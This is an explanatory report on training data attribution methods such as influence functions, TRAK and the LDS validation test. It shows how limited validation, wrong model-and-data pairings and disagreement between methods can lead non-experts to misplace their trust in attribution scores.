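# Misplaced trust in training data attribution scores: how non-experts may misread them

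## What an attribution score says, and what it does not

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. An attribution method takes a trained model, its training data and one output, such as a sentence or a picture, and gives each training example a number called an attribution score. Researchers use these scores to choose and clean training data, trace a language model's factual claims, look for poisoned examples and work out how much a data owner might deserve to be paid (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*).

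Much of the software for computing attribution scores is free. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) came with code that anyone can run. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) came with a web viewer for the influential training texts behind the answers of a language model with 8 billion parameters. Someone with no training in the field who sees a score this way may take it for proof of where an output came from. Only studies of people can show whether this happens. How the methods work determines what the scores can show, and we need to know that before we can say which readings are mistakes.

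### The influence function, worked by hand

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example, and an optimisation program then changes the parameters step by step to lower the average loss. Each step is based on the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Large language models usually go through this twice, first in pretraining on a very large general collection of text and then in fine-tuning on a smaller set chosen for some task. The final parameters do not record which texts changed them, so attribution methods have to reconstruct the contributions afterwards.

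The cleanest definition of a contribution is a subtraction. Train the model with the example, train it again without, and compare the two outputs. The difference is the example's counterfactual influence. With millions of examples nobody can afford a retraining for each, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of deleting an example, one imagines turning its weight in the average loss very slightly up or down, calculates how the parameters would respond, and extends that response in a straight line to the point where the weight reaches zero. Each of n examples has weight 1/n, so deletion means a change of −1/n. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, the influence function then gives

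$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here z is the training example and n is the number of examples. θ̂ is the parameters after training, and θ̂ with the subscript −z is the parameters that training without z would have produced. The function f is the output of interest expressed as a single number, for instance the loss on a test sentence. The last term, ∇ℓ(z; θ̂), is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how sensitive that loss is to each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describe its curvature. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrain the parameters more there. ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each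 parameter, and ⊤ means that these sensitivities are multiplied by the parameter changes entry by entry and the results added up.

For example, suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single parameter that predicts their mean, 4. Training produces the mean if the loss on each example is half the squared difference between the example and the prediction. The output is the parameter itself, so ∇f is 1. The loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so H is also 1. The gradient for an example is the prediction minus the example, so for the 10 it is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is therefore (1/4)(−6) = −1.5. Retraining without the 10 gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, so the true change is −2.

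| Example removed | New mean | Exact change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Every estimate is a quarter short because the formula assumes the mean changes in a straight line. As the 10 loses weight, the other three numbers make up more of the total, so the mean falls faster and faster, while the formula keeps to the initial rate. In this model the shortfall is 1/n of the true change, so with a million examples it would hardly matter. Another error is harder to get rid of. Individual contributions need not add up to the combined effect, even when each is exactly right. Removing the 3 and the 10 together takes the mean to 1.5, a change of −2.5, but the two exact single changes add up to only −1.67.

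The estimates are harder to justify for neural networks, because the derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point and training that has reached it, and neural networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and they argued that the approximation stays useful beyond such cases. But Deng and colleagues review later work showing that the estimates vary with model size and training settings, and that in deep networks the usual calculation tracks a somewhat different quantity from the effect of removing an example and retraining. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute. IBM's *Unreliable source attribution risk for AI* (2025), an entry in the company's catalogue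 of AI risks, states that current techniques rest on approximations and that the attributions "might be incorrect".

### What the number means depends on the method

Influence functions are only one kind of attribution score, and two scores with the same name may estimate different things. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks how the loss on a test example changed each time training used a given example. TracIn describes one training run, and it does not directly show what would have happened without the training example, since other data might have taught the model the same thing later. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the software library quanda, also lists methods that fit a simpler stand-in model and methods that look for training examples the model represents similarly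 to the test example.

Even the sign of a score depends on convention. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In Koh and Liang's version, a helpful example gets a negative score because giving it more weight lowers the loss. A reader who applies one convention to scores from the other will mistake the most helpful examples for the most harmful.

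The size of a score is also hard to interpret. The 2020 work on data artifacts rescales each score against all the others for the same prediction, so a 3 means "three standard deviations above the average training example" and does not correspond to a fixed amount of confidence. Chang and colleagues rescale the gradients to equal length, which turns each score into a cosine between −1 and 1. A 0.4 on that scale describes the angle between two gradients, though it is easy to misread as 40 percent of something.

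The top-ranked training example can still have a very small effect on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that with millions of training examples, leaving one out generally does little to a model's overall behaviour. Deng and colleagues report that models trained with and without the example are often indistinguishable, even after averaging over several retrainings. So the "most influential" example may rank first among a million examples, none of which would have mattered alone.

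### Checking scores against retraining

Retraining a model once per training example is impractical, but retraining it a few hundred times on random parts of the data is feasible for small models. Park and colleagues' test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), relies on this. One draws random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For each subset, the sum of its examples' attribution scores is the method's prediction of that model's output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

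Suppose there are four subsets, and the method ranks their outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 from lowest to highest. After retraining, the actual ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank is off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6. The method correctly separated the two low subsets from the two high ones but reversed the order within each pair. With so few subsets, this score is weak evidence, because a random order would score 0.6 or higher about one time in five (5 of the 24 possible orders).

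A rank correlation does not measure scale either. In the four-number model, 1, 2, 3 and 10 form six possible pairs. If we add up the influence scores in each pair, with the signs flipped so that a positive score means the example raises the mean, the sums rank the pairs' means in exactly the right order. The LDS is therefore a perfect 1, even though every estimate understated the true effect by a quarter.

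Real values are much lower than 1. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each and averaged the result over 2,000 test examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, their method TRAK reached between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many independently trained models it used to compute the scores. The other methods they tested that needed similarly little computation did much worse. A value of 0.35 does not mean that TRAK is right 35 percent of the time, and TRAK's own errors do not account for the whole gap between 0.35 and 1.

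Part of the gap comes from noise in the LDS, which is still the standard test. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) studied what distorts it. Two models trained on identical data differ because their starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. If λ is the variance from this randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and R is the number of retrainings per subset, the measured correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). (This holds for the ordinary Pearson correlation; the rank version shrinks in a similar way.) On CIFAR-10 they estimated a median λ of 3.43, which means that retraining on the same data changed the output more than changing the data did. At that value, with five retrainings per subset, even a flawless method would score only about 0.77. Randomness in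 the attribution method also lowers the score, and using too few subsets biases it, though Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this. With their correction, averaged over many test examples, as few as four subsets gave a value within about 3 percent of the value from 300.

The LDS has a more serious limit for someone using one particular downloaded model. It concerns the average behaviour of many retrained models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that it cannot evaluate attribution for a specific model checkpoint (one saved set of parameters), which is what the user has. Nobody can run the test for the pretraining of large language models; Chang and colleagues call it intractable and use a weaker substitute. The scores the public is most likely to be curious about, those for big chatbots, therefore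 have the least direct validation. The software does not supply a check either, since it will return scores even for a model that never saw the data.

### Four questions that one score cannot settle

People bring at least four questions to a list of scored training examples: whether a text is similar to the output, whether it changed the output, whether it supports the claim in the output, and whether the model copied from it. With trained models, the answers to these questions can differ, although in ordinary life they tend to go together. For example, if a student essay resembles an encyclopedia article, repeats its facts and shares its sentences, the student probably drew on the article and would have written a different essay without it.

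Similarity and influence are the easiest pair to confuse, partly because they overlap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that influential training images are likely to look similar to the test image, and often they do. But Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that made their digit classifier less likely to recognise another 7. Park and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions. The nearest neighbour of one test picture, a polar bear, got a negative TRAK score, which means TRAK estimated that it weakened the match between picture and caption. When they retrained the model without the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a target, under half a percent of the data, the model's similarity between target picture and caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours instead lowered it by 0.11.

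Influence and support differed in Park and colleagues' experiment on facts. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) had introduced the task of fact tracing, or finding the training examples behind a factual assertion, along with a benchmark that records which passages express which fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on these passages and examined facts it answered correctly only afterwards. TRAK was much worse at finding passages that stated the fact than BM25, a decades-old formula for keyword search. TRAK scored 0.42 and BM25 scored 0.77 on a measure that is 1 when a correct passage always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

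The researchers then removed three different sets of passages, retrained the model after each removal, and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing the passages most similar to the questions, as ranked by BM25, cut accuracy by 10 percent. Removing the passages that state the facts cut it by 12 percent, and removing the passages TRAK selected cut it by 34 percent. Most of the passages with the largest effect on the model's answers did not state those answers.

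Park and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn a fact from a text that doesn't contain it. It might combine statements, such as one placing the largest pyramid in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt. Or it might pick up a pattern from a sentence like "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" that helps it answer that a person from Korea is Korean. Someone who checked the training data for the claim about Korea and found the sentence about Bulgaria at the top of the tool's list would probably conclude that the tool was broken or that the model had made the answer up, but the result wouldn't justify either conclusion.

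This test used a small model (about 300 million parameters) and fifty questions, and the inventors of TRAK ran it on their own method. Mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of the gap, though hardly all of it. Chang and colleagues found the same split at a much larger scale, in an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Keyword search was better at finding passages that contain the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affect the model's answer. They measured that effect by giving the finished model one extra training step on a passage, so their result concerns adding text, whereas Park and colleagues removed it. Many of the influential passages only reinforced a common name or a type of relation. The gap shrank as models grew and trained on more text, but it did not close.

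Chang and colleagues also show that a good result on a small test may not hold on a larger one. When they ran TRAK with 300 distractor passages per question, it scored 0.40 on the search measure, close to the published figure. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score dropped to 0.001.

An influence score cannot show whether a model copied a text, which is usually what a photographer or novelist has in mind when asking "did it take this from me?" A search for verbatim matches, the approach of the public tool OLMoTrace, can establish that the same words occur in the training data. A high influence score cannot, because a text can change an output without contributing a single phrase to it. A model can also copy a text whose score is low. If a licence notice occurs ten thousand times in the training data, a model may reproduce it word for word, yet deleting any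 one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy's counterfactual influence would be close to zero. Deng and colleagues add that the field has no agreed definition of harmful memorization for generative models, so even specialists apply attribution to questions about copying by rule of thumb.

Over-reading a score means drawing a stronger conclusion from it than its method supports. Probably the most natural way to over-read is to treat an answer to one of the four questions as an answer to another, which can happen even when the score contains no error.

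### Trust, and who counts as a non-expert

Over-reading an attribution score means misunderstanding what it means, whereas trust is an attitude. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trusting a model as believing it will keep to some contract and accepting being vulnerable to what it does. A "contract" is any stated expectation, such as correct predictions or equal treatment of two groups. Trust in this sense requires something to be at stake, so an illustrator who pays a lawyer because of a score is trusting it, but a student idly clicking through training examples is not.

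Their definition is for AI systems to which users ascribe something like intentions, and an attribution score is simpler than that. The idea of a contract is still useful because it requires users to specify what they are trusting the score to do. Each of the four questions is a different contract. A method may be reliable for finding texts that changed an output but useless for finding texts that support it, so a tool's trustworthiness can only be judged for a specific question.

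On this account, trust is warranted if trustworthiness caused it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who believes a model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since both cost money, but the user's trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse behind the same interface. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. For attribution, one could replace the real scores with random ones. If readers are just as confident afterwards, their confidence did not depend on the quality of the scores.

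Misplaced trust, the subject of the cases that follow, differs slightly from unwarranted trust. It is confidence in a score that isn't justified by the score's reliability for the purpose at hand. Someone who believes an accurate score because the website looks professional has unwarranted trust, but no harm comes of it. Someone who accepts TRAK's top-ranked picture as the one a generator copied, because they have studied TRAK's results on retraining, has better reasons for their trust, but it is still misplaced. Overreliance is acting on a score, or letting it replace one's own checking, more than its reliability justifies. The distinction matters when reading experiments because a questionnaire about confidence measures trust, a count of wrong decisions measures reliance, and one can change without the other.

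Trust can also be too low. Jacovi and Miller connect too much trust with misuse of a system and too little with disuse, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise predicts either misuse or disuse when trust is not based on trustworthiness. In its risk entry, IBM warns mainly about too little trust, because poor attributions make it hard for users and auditors to understand and trust the model. A reader who can't tell that an attribution is poor may instead trust it too much.

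In this report, a non-expert is anyone who uses attribution output without knowing how the method behind it works, regardless of intelligence or general technical skill. This includes the illustrator and the lawyer, but also a programmer who can install an attribution package but has never asked what the Hessian approximation does, or a physician who understands the X-rays in a training set but not gradients. Mathematical training doesn't fully protect against misplaced trust either. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite some understanding of the models' mathematics.

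## Computing scores on a downloaded model

Suppose a programmer at a small publisher suspects that a chatbot's developer trained it on the publisher's articles. The chatbot is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, and the programmer has 5,000 of the articles in a folder. The programmer uses a free attribution library to rank these articles by their scores for one of the chatbot's answers. The top article is about the same subject as the answer, and the programmer sends it to a lawyer.

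Every step before going to a lawyer is now fairly easy. But the ranking is no evidence that the model was trained on the articles, because the software library would have produced a ranking even if the training data had included none of them.

### From download to ranking

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that installs with one command and works with language models in the standard format of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The user writes a settings file naming a model, a dataset to score and a set of queries, and runs it. The paper's sample file is under twenty lines long. It pairs SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, with dolmino-mix, a public text collection, and takes its queries from a test of biosecurity knowledge. Quirke and colleagues don't mention whether SmolLM3 was trained on that collection, and the file has no line where a user would state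 this.

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that can be added to an existing program by changing a few lines. The user supplies the model, its saved parameters, a loss function and two data loaders (routines that feed in examples), one for the training data and one for the test data. The last line of the paper's demonstration returns the scores. The user is responsible for making sure that the first loader holds the data the model was trained on.

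Neither library could easily check whether the user's texts were in the training data, because the trained parameters contain no list of training texts to compare them with. The software calculates a gradient for each text, and it can do this for any text the model can process, including one written after the model was trained.

The libraries' advice is mostly about choosing a method. Quirke and colleagues recommend using the closest method to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate what each example contributed. They tested four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on parts of the data. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. SOURCE, an approximation that needs less compute, scored 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar,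 two kinds of influence function that need only the finished model, scored 0.26 and 0.18.

MAGIC and SOURCE need saved states from the training run. The developers of Llama and Qwen, two popular families of open-weight models, release only the final parameters. Quirke and colleagues note that the two methods therefore work on these models only for fine-tuning that users do themselves. They also suggest MAGIC when the exact order of the influential examples matters. The publisher's programmer cares a great deal about which article comes first, but can run only the weaker methods. The sample settings file has TrackStar, the weakest of the four.

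Bergson includes a command for measuring the LDS, but it requires retraining the model hundreds of times. For models too large for that, the library supplies a set of synthetic facts and tests whether a method can find the texts that imply them. A good result would show that the method can work, but not that the user had scored the right data.

When users do know the training data, the same software can give results worth acting on. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens they had chosen themselves, so they could be sure which data to score. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved the model's biosecurity answers. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on the biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10 percent.

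### How much developers disclose

Most people who download a model are in a worse position. They would usually look for information about its training data in the model card, a description that the developer can attach to the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67 percent of the roughly 2 million models on Hugging Face, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498, though their quality was very uneven. But in a manual check of 500 cards for *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), nearly 68 percent had no information about training data.

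Hugging Face also has a metadata field where developers can name their training datasets. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked this field in August 2025 for about 152,000 models, comprising those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They could link only 26 percent of the models to a dataset on the hub, even counting datasets listed for an ancestor. Part of the problem is that a named dataset can be hard to find. The researchers could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 different dataset names that developers had given.

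Those counts give an obscure model the same weight as a famous one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) weighted models by downloads instead. They paid annotators to examine 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads from the hub. Up to the end of 2022, 79 percent of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 that share had fallen to just under 40 percent, and the share for models with undisclosed data had risen from 10 to 43 percent.

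A disclosed dataset may also be only part of a model's training data, because many models on the hub are adapted from others. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot on a public set of 10,000 dialogues and names that set, users still may not know what the base model trained on. They would need both datasets to score all of the chatbot's training data.

### How TRAK calculates a score

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to attribution scores when the model is the wrong one or has not yet trained on the data. Most of their tests use TRAK, a method by Park and colleagues. TRAK builds on logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, because attribution is well understood for it. A neural network is far more complicated, but small changes in its parameters change its output almost in proportion. Near the end of training, it therefore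 behaves roughly like a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's own gradients.

For the smallest GPT-2, a gradient has 124 million entries. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it into a short list of numbers, 512 for the image and music models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 2,048 for GPT-2. This roughly preserves how well two gradients line up. TRAK then applies a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. In simplified form, the score of training example i for an output z is

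$$\tau_i(z) = (1-p_i)\;\phi(z)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i$$

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients for the output and example i, and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients for all the examples. The middle term replaces the inverse Hessian in an influence function and reduces the weight of directions that many examples share. The factor 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer on example i, lowers the scores of examples the model already gets right with confidence, because training on them changes the parameters little. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from five or ten models, each trained on a random half of the data.

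For example, suppose each gradient is compressed to a single number, which is 2 for the output and 1, 2 and −1 for three candidate texts. The middle term is then 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or 1/6. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on the first text, 0.9 on the second and 0.5 on the third, the scores are 0.17, 0.07 and −0.17. Suppose instead that the model never trained on the second text and gives the right answer on it a probability of only 0.5. With the same gradient, the second text's score rises to 0.33, the highest of the three. In a real model the gradient would change too, so unseen texts do not necessarily score higher. But the formula does not lower a text's score because the model never trained on it.

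### Scores from stand-ins and untrained models

Zhang and colleagues consider outsiders who want to attribute a model's outputs, such as data providers hoping for payment. In the standard setting, the outsider has the trained model and knows its full design. In other scenarios, the outsider has less information. With GPT-3, outsiders know only the general architecture (the type of network) but can send the model queries. When a developer describes a model in a blog post without releasing it, outsiders know the architecture but can't send queries. Users of the music generator Suno can send queries but don't know the architecture. Outsiders can't query a bank's internal risk model and don't know its architecture. In the last scenario, the outsider knows the full design but can't afford to train the model.

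In all of these scenarios the outsider has the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that without the data there is nothing to attribute an output to. They also point to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, although a summary would not be enough to compute scores. They acknowledge that outsiders still lack the data for many generative models. The publisher's programmer is in the opposite position to the outsiders they studied, with full access to the model but none to its training data.

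An outsider without the model can train a proxy model on the same data and compute the scores on the proxy. To test this, Zhang and colleagues retrained each target model on 50 random subsets of its data and measured how well the proxy's TRAK scores predicted the retrained models' outputs. The targets were a ResNet-9 trained to distinguish photos of cats and dogs, a Music Transformer trained on piano pieces, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 Wikipedia passages.

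| Target | Model used for the scores | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| | Simple three-layer network | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
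| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

They conclude that a proxy of a different size can work well if its architecture is similar, and most of the results support this. TinyResNet did much better than the simple three-layer network, although it has fewer parameters. But similarity is hard to judge from the outside. ResNet-18 sounds similar to ResNet-9 but did worse than a plain convolutional network. The nine-layer Music Transformer differed from its target only in the number of layers, yet its LDS was more than a third lower. Someone who picked a proxy by its name could get poor scores and would have no way to notice, since measuring the LDS requires retraining the target.

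Making the proxy imitate the target also didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of proxies to match both the data and the target's outputs. The outputs became more alike, but the LDS barely changed, rising from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18. Two models can give similar answers and still have quite different gradients, and therefore quite different attributions.

For the scenario without training, the researchers computed scores on networks whose parameters were still random. They used two simple classifiers of handwritten digits and ResNet-9, and four attribution methods. TRAK's scores predicted the outputs of properly trained models better than chance, and they improved when TRAK averaged over more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance, but by smaller margins, while representer point selection was close to random. When the researchers mislabelled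 a tenth of a 1,000-example dataset, TRAK's scores from untrained networks identified the mislabelled examples better than guessing.

They then compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on the Wikipedia passages. Scores had an LDS of 0.182 before fine-tuning and 0.161 after. The difference is too small to show that fine-tuning makes scores worse, especially as a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 0.169 in the proxy experiment, but fine-tuning on the passages gave no visible advantage in scoring them.

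Zhang and colleagues see this as good news, and it is for choosing training data. Someone preparing a training run wants to know which texts would improve the model. A gradient from an untrained model already shows which way a text would push the parameters and whether that would also help on the test. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a fresh GPT-2 on only the 60 percent of passages with the highest scores. Its loss was lower than after fine-tuning on a random 60 percent, and selecting passages by their scores from before fine-tuning worked about as well as using scores from after it. A developer could therefore filter data before doing any training.

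The same result is bad news for anyone who wants to know what a model has already learned from. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 had learned nothing from the passages, yet its scores for them were as good as the fine-tuned model's. The experiment was in effect an unintended negative control, a run in which no real link can exist. If a method gives informative scores whether or not the model trained on a text, a high score can't show that the model trained on it. The programmer wants to know whether the model saw the articles at all, which is a separate research problem called membership inference. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their study.

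### What an LDS of 0.18 means for one document

Even if the programmer had the right dataset, the top of the list would be a weak guide. TrackStar in Bergson's test and the GPT-2 that had not been fine-tuned both had an LDS of about 0.18. If the predictions and the real outputs roughly follow bell curves, a method with that LDS will pick the subset with the higher output from a random pair about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss and about 94 for a method with an LDS of 0.98. Noise in the retraining, which can lower an LDS, explains little of TrackStar's result, because MAGIC scored 0.98 on the same retrained models.

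We can make a similar estimate for a single document. If the documents' effects roughly add up, the LDS is close to the ordinary correlation between their scores and their true effects. Among 4,656 passages, the highest score would typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.18, the expected true effect of that passage is only 0.18 × 3.7, or about 0.7 standard deviations above average. We would then expect nearly a third of the passages, around 1,500, to have a larger effect than the top-scoring one. This is only a rough guide, because real effects don't have to follow a bell curve and a near-copy of the output might well have the largest effect.

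This weak correlation is more useful for choosing a large group of passages. By the same reasoning, the best-scoring 60 percent would have an average effect only about 0.12 standard deviations above the mean. But that small advantage is dependable, because the errors in individual scores mostly cancel out over some 2,800 passages. The lawyer has only one article, so errors can't cancel out in this way.

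Deng and colleagues tested how well nine attribution algorithms in dattri predicted the effect of leaving one example out of a neural network's training data, and all nine did about as well as random guessing. TRAK was much better than random at predicting the effect of removing large groups. The single-example results were probably poor partly because random variation between training runs hides the effect of one example. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, averaged out much of this variation. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages, left out 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. The correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for an older one called LoGRA. So the scores contain information about individual examples, but detecting it took 2,550 training runs of a small model.

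Li and colleagues also examined the top-ranked examples for two larger models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. The developers of both have released their fine-tuning data, so the examples came from data the models had actually trained on. Another language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked example for 1,000 queries per model. With Li and colleagues' method, it rated the example completely irrelevant for 18 percent of queries on OLMo and 16 percent on Apertus, compared with 32 and 41 percent with LoGRA. For one question about group theory, LoGRA's top example was a refusal to retrieve Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password.

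An irrelevant example can still be influential, so some of these may not be mistakes. A relevant example can also have little influence, which is more likely to fool a reader. On OLMo, Li and colleagues compared LoGRA with a simple method that picks training examples the model represents similarly to the query. The simple method's top examples were more relevant, with an average rating of 2.83 out of 5 against 2.49 for LoGRA's. But when the researchers gave the model one extra training step on each method's highest-ranked examples, the simple method's examples raised the probability of the model's answer about a quarter as much as LoGRA's did.

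### Whether easier access raises the risk

In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a library that explains the outputs of Hugging Face language models, either by highlighting the input words that mattered most or by identifying broader concepts inside the model. They expect easier access to such tools to help with auditing and debugging, but they warn that the results "can be misread as faithful causal explanations". They note that people tend to over-interpret explanations or see what they expected to see, and they advise users to treat an explanation as a clue and to test it, for example by changing the input.

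In one example, a practitioner is debugging a model that recognises emotions. The highlighted words look plausible, but the model keeps making mistakes because two data sources number the emotions differently. The highlights do not reveal this mismatch.

Poché and colleagues exclude training data attribution from their library, so their warning applies to it only by analogy. If anything, it should apply more strongly, because the scores are harder to check. A user who doubts a highlighted word can delete it and rerun the model in seconds, but checking a highly ranked training example would mean retraining the model without it.

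The papers on attribution tools contain few warnings of this kind. *Bergson*'s ethics statement is about dangerous biological knowledge, and Li and colleagues mention no particular social consequences of reducing the computation needed for attribution. Park and colleagues caution that judging a method by looking at its top examples is often "subjective and unreliable", but they were writing for researchers who compare methods and can retrain models. Someone with a downloaded model can usually check the scores only by looking at the top examples.

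The claim that wider access raises the risk is therefore an inference. The software accepts any pairing of model and dataset, most developers don't disclose enough for users to find the right one, and a wrong pairing still produces a tidy ranking. This makes mistaken attributions easier to produce, but none of these works tested how often users make or believe them. Wider access also has benefits, since a careful amateur can now examine a model such as OLMo with the right data.

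Computing time discourages people from scoring everything a model trained on, but it does little to stop them from scoring a small folder of documents that the model may never have seen. Li and colleagues needed about 68 hours on a high-end data-centre processor to prepare OLMo's 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for scoring, and they did not attempt the much larger pretraining data. At the same rate, the publisher's 5,000 articles would take about ten minutes to prepare.

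## When methods disagree about the same output

Suppose the publisher's programmer doubts the first ranking and runs a second method on the same model, articles and answer. If the same article came first again, that would look like confirmation, but often the second list will be quite different, and neither program will report an error. How much the lists differ depends largely on the kind of information each method uses.

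### Twelve methods on the same documents

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods with one another. Four use gradients, including one influence function. Three use the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate language model produces from texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other three, including BM25, measure shared words. The word-based and embedding-based methods do not use the model whose output they are supposed to explain.

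The researchers took seven open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets, covering general instructions, maths, coding, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They then compared the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

The methods mostly grouped by the kind of information they use, and the grouping was similar across models and datasets. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. Whole rankings often differed even within a group. The influence function differs from the plain gradient methods mainly in that it corrects for curvature, yet Schoenegger and Roth also describe the correlation between these methods' rankings as negligible, though higher than between groups.

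They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would score higher. For each output, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a simple classifier on 80 percent of them, using only the difference between the first method's two scores as input. Guessing would be right half the time. On the remaining pairs, accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-based and embedding-based methods.

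Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even if their full rankings barely correlate, but their test also counts a reversed ranking as agreement. The classifier has only a single score difference to go on, so it can only learn to follow the first method's order or reverse it. Let τ be the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The accuracy for each output is then about (1 + |τ|)/2, so an accuracy of 0.75 means that τ is about 0.5 or about −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably gave similar orders for some outputs and roughly opposite orders for others. Where the orders are roughly opposite, one method's most helpful documents would be among the other's most harmful.

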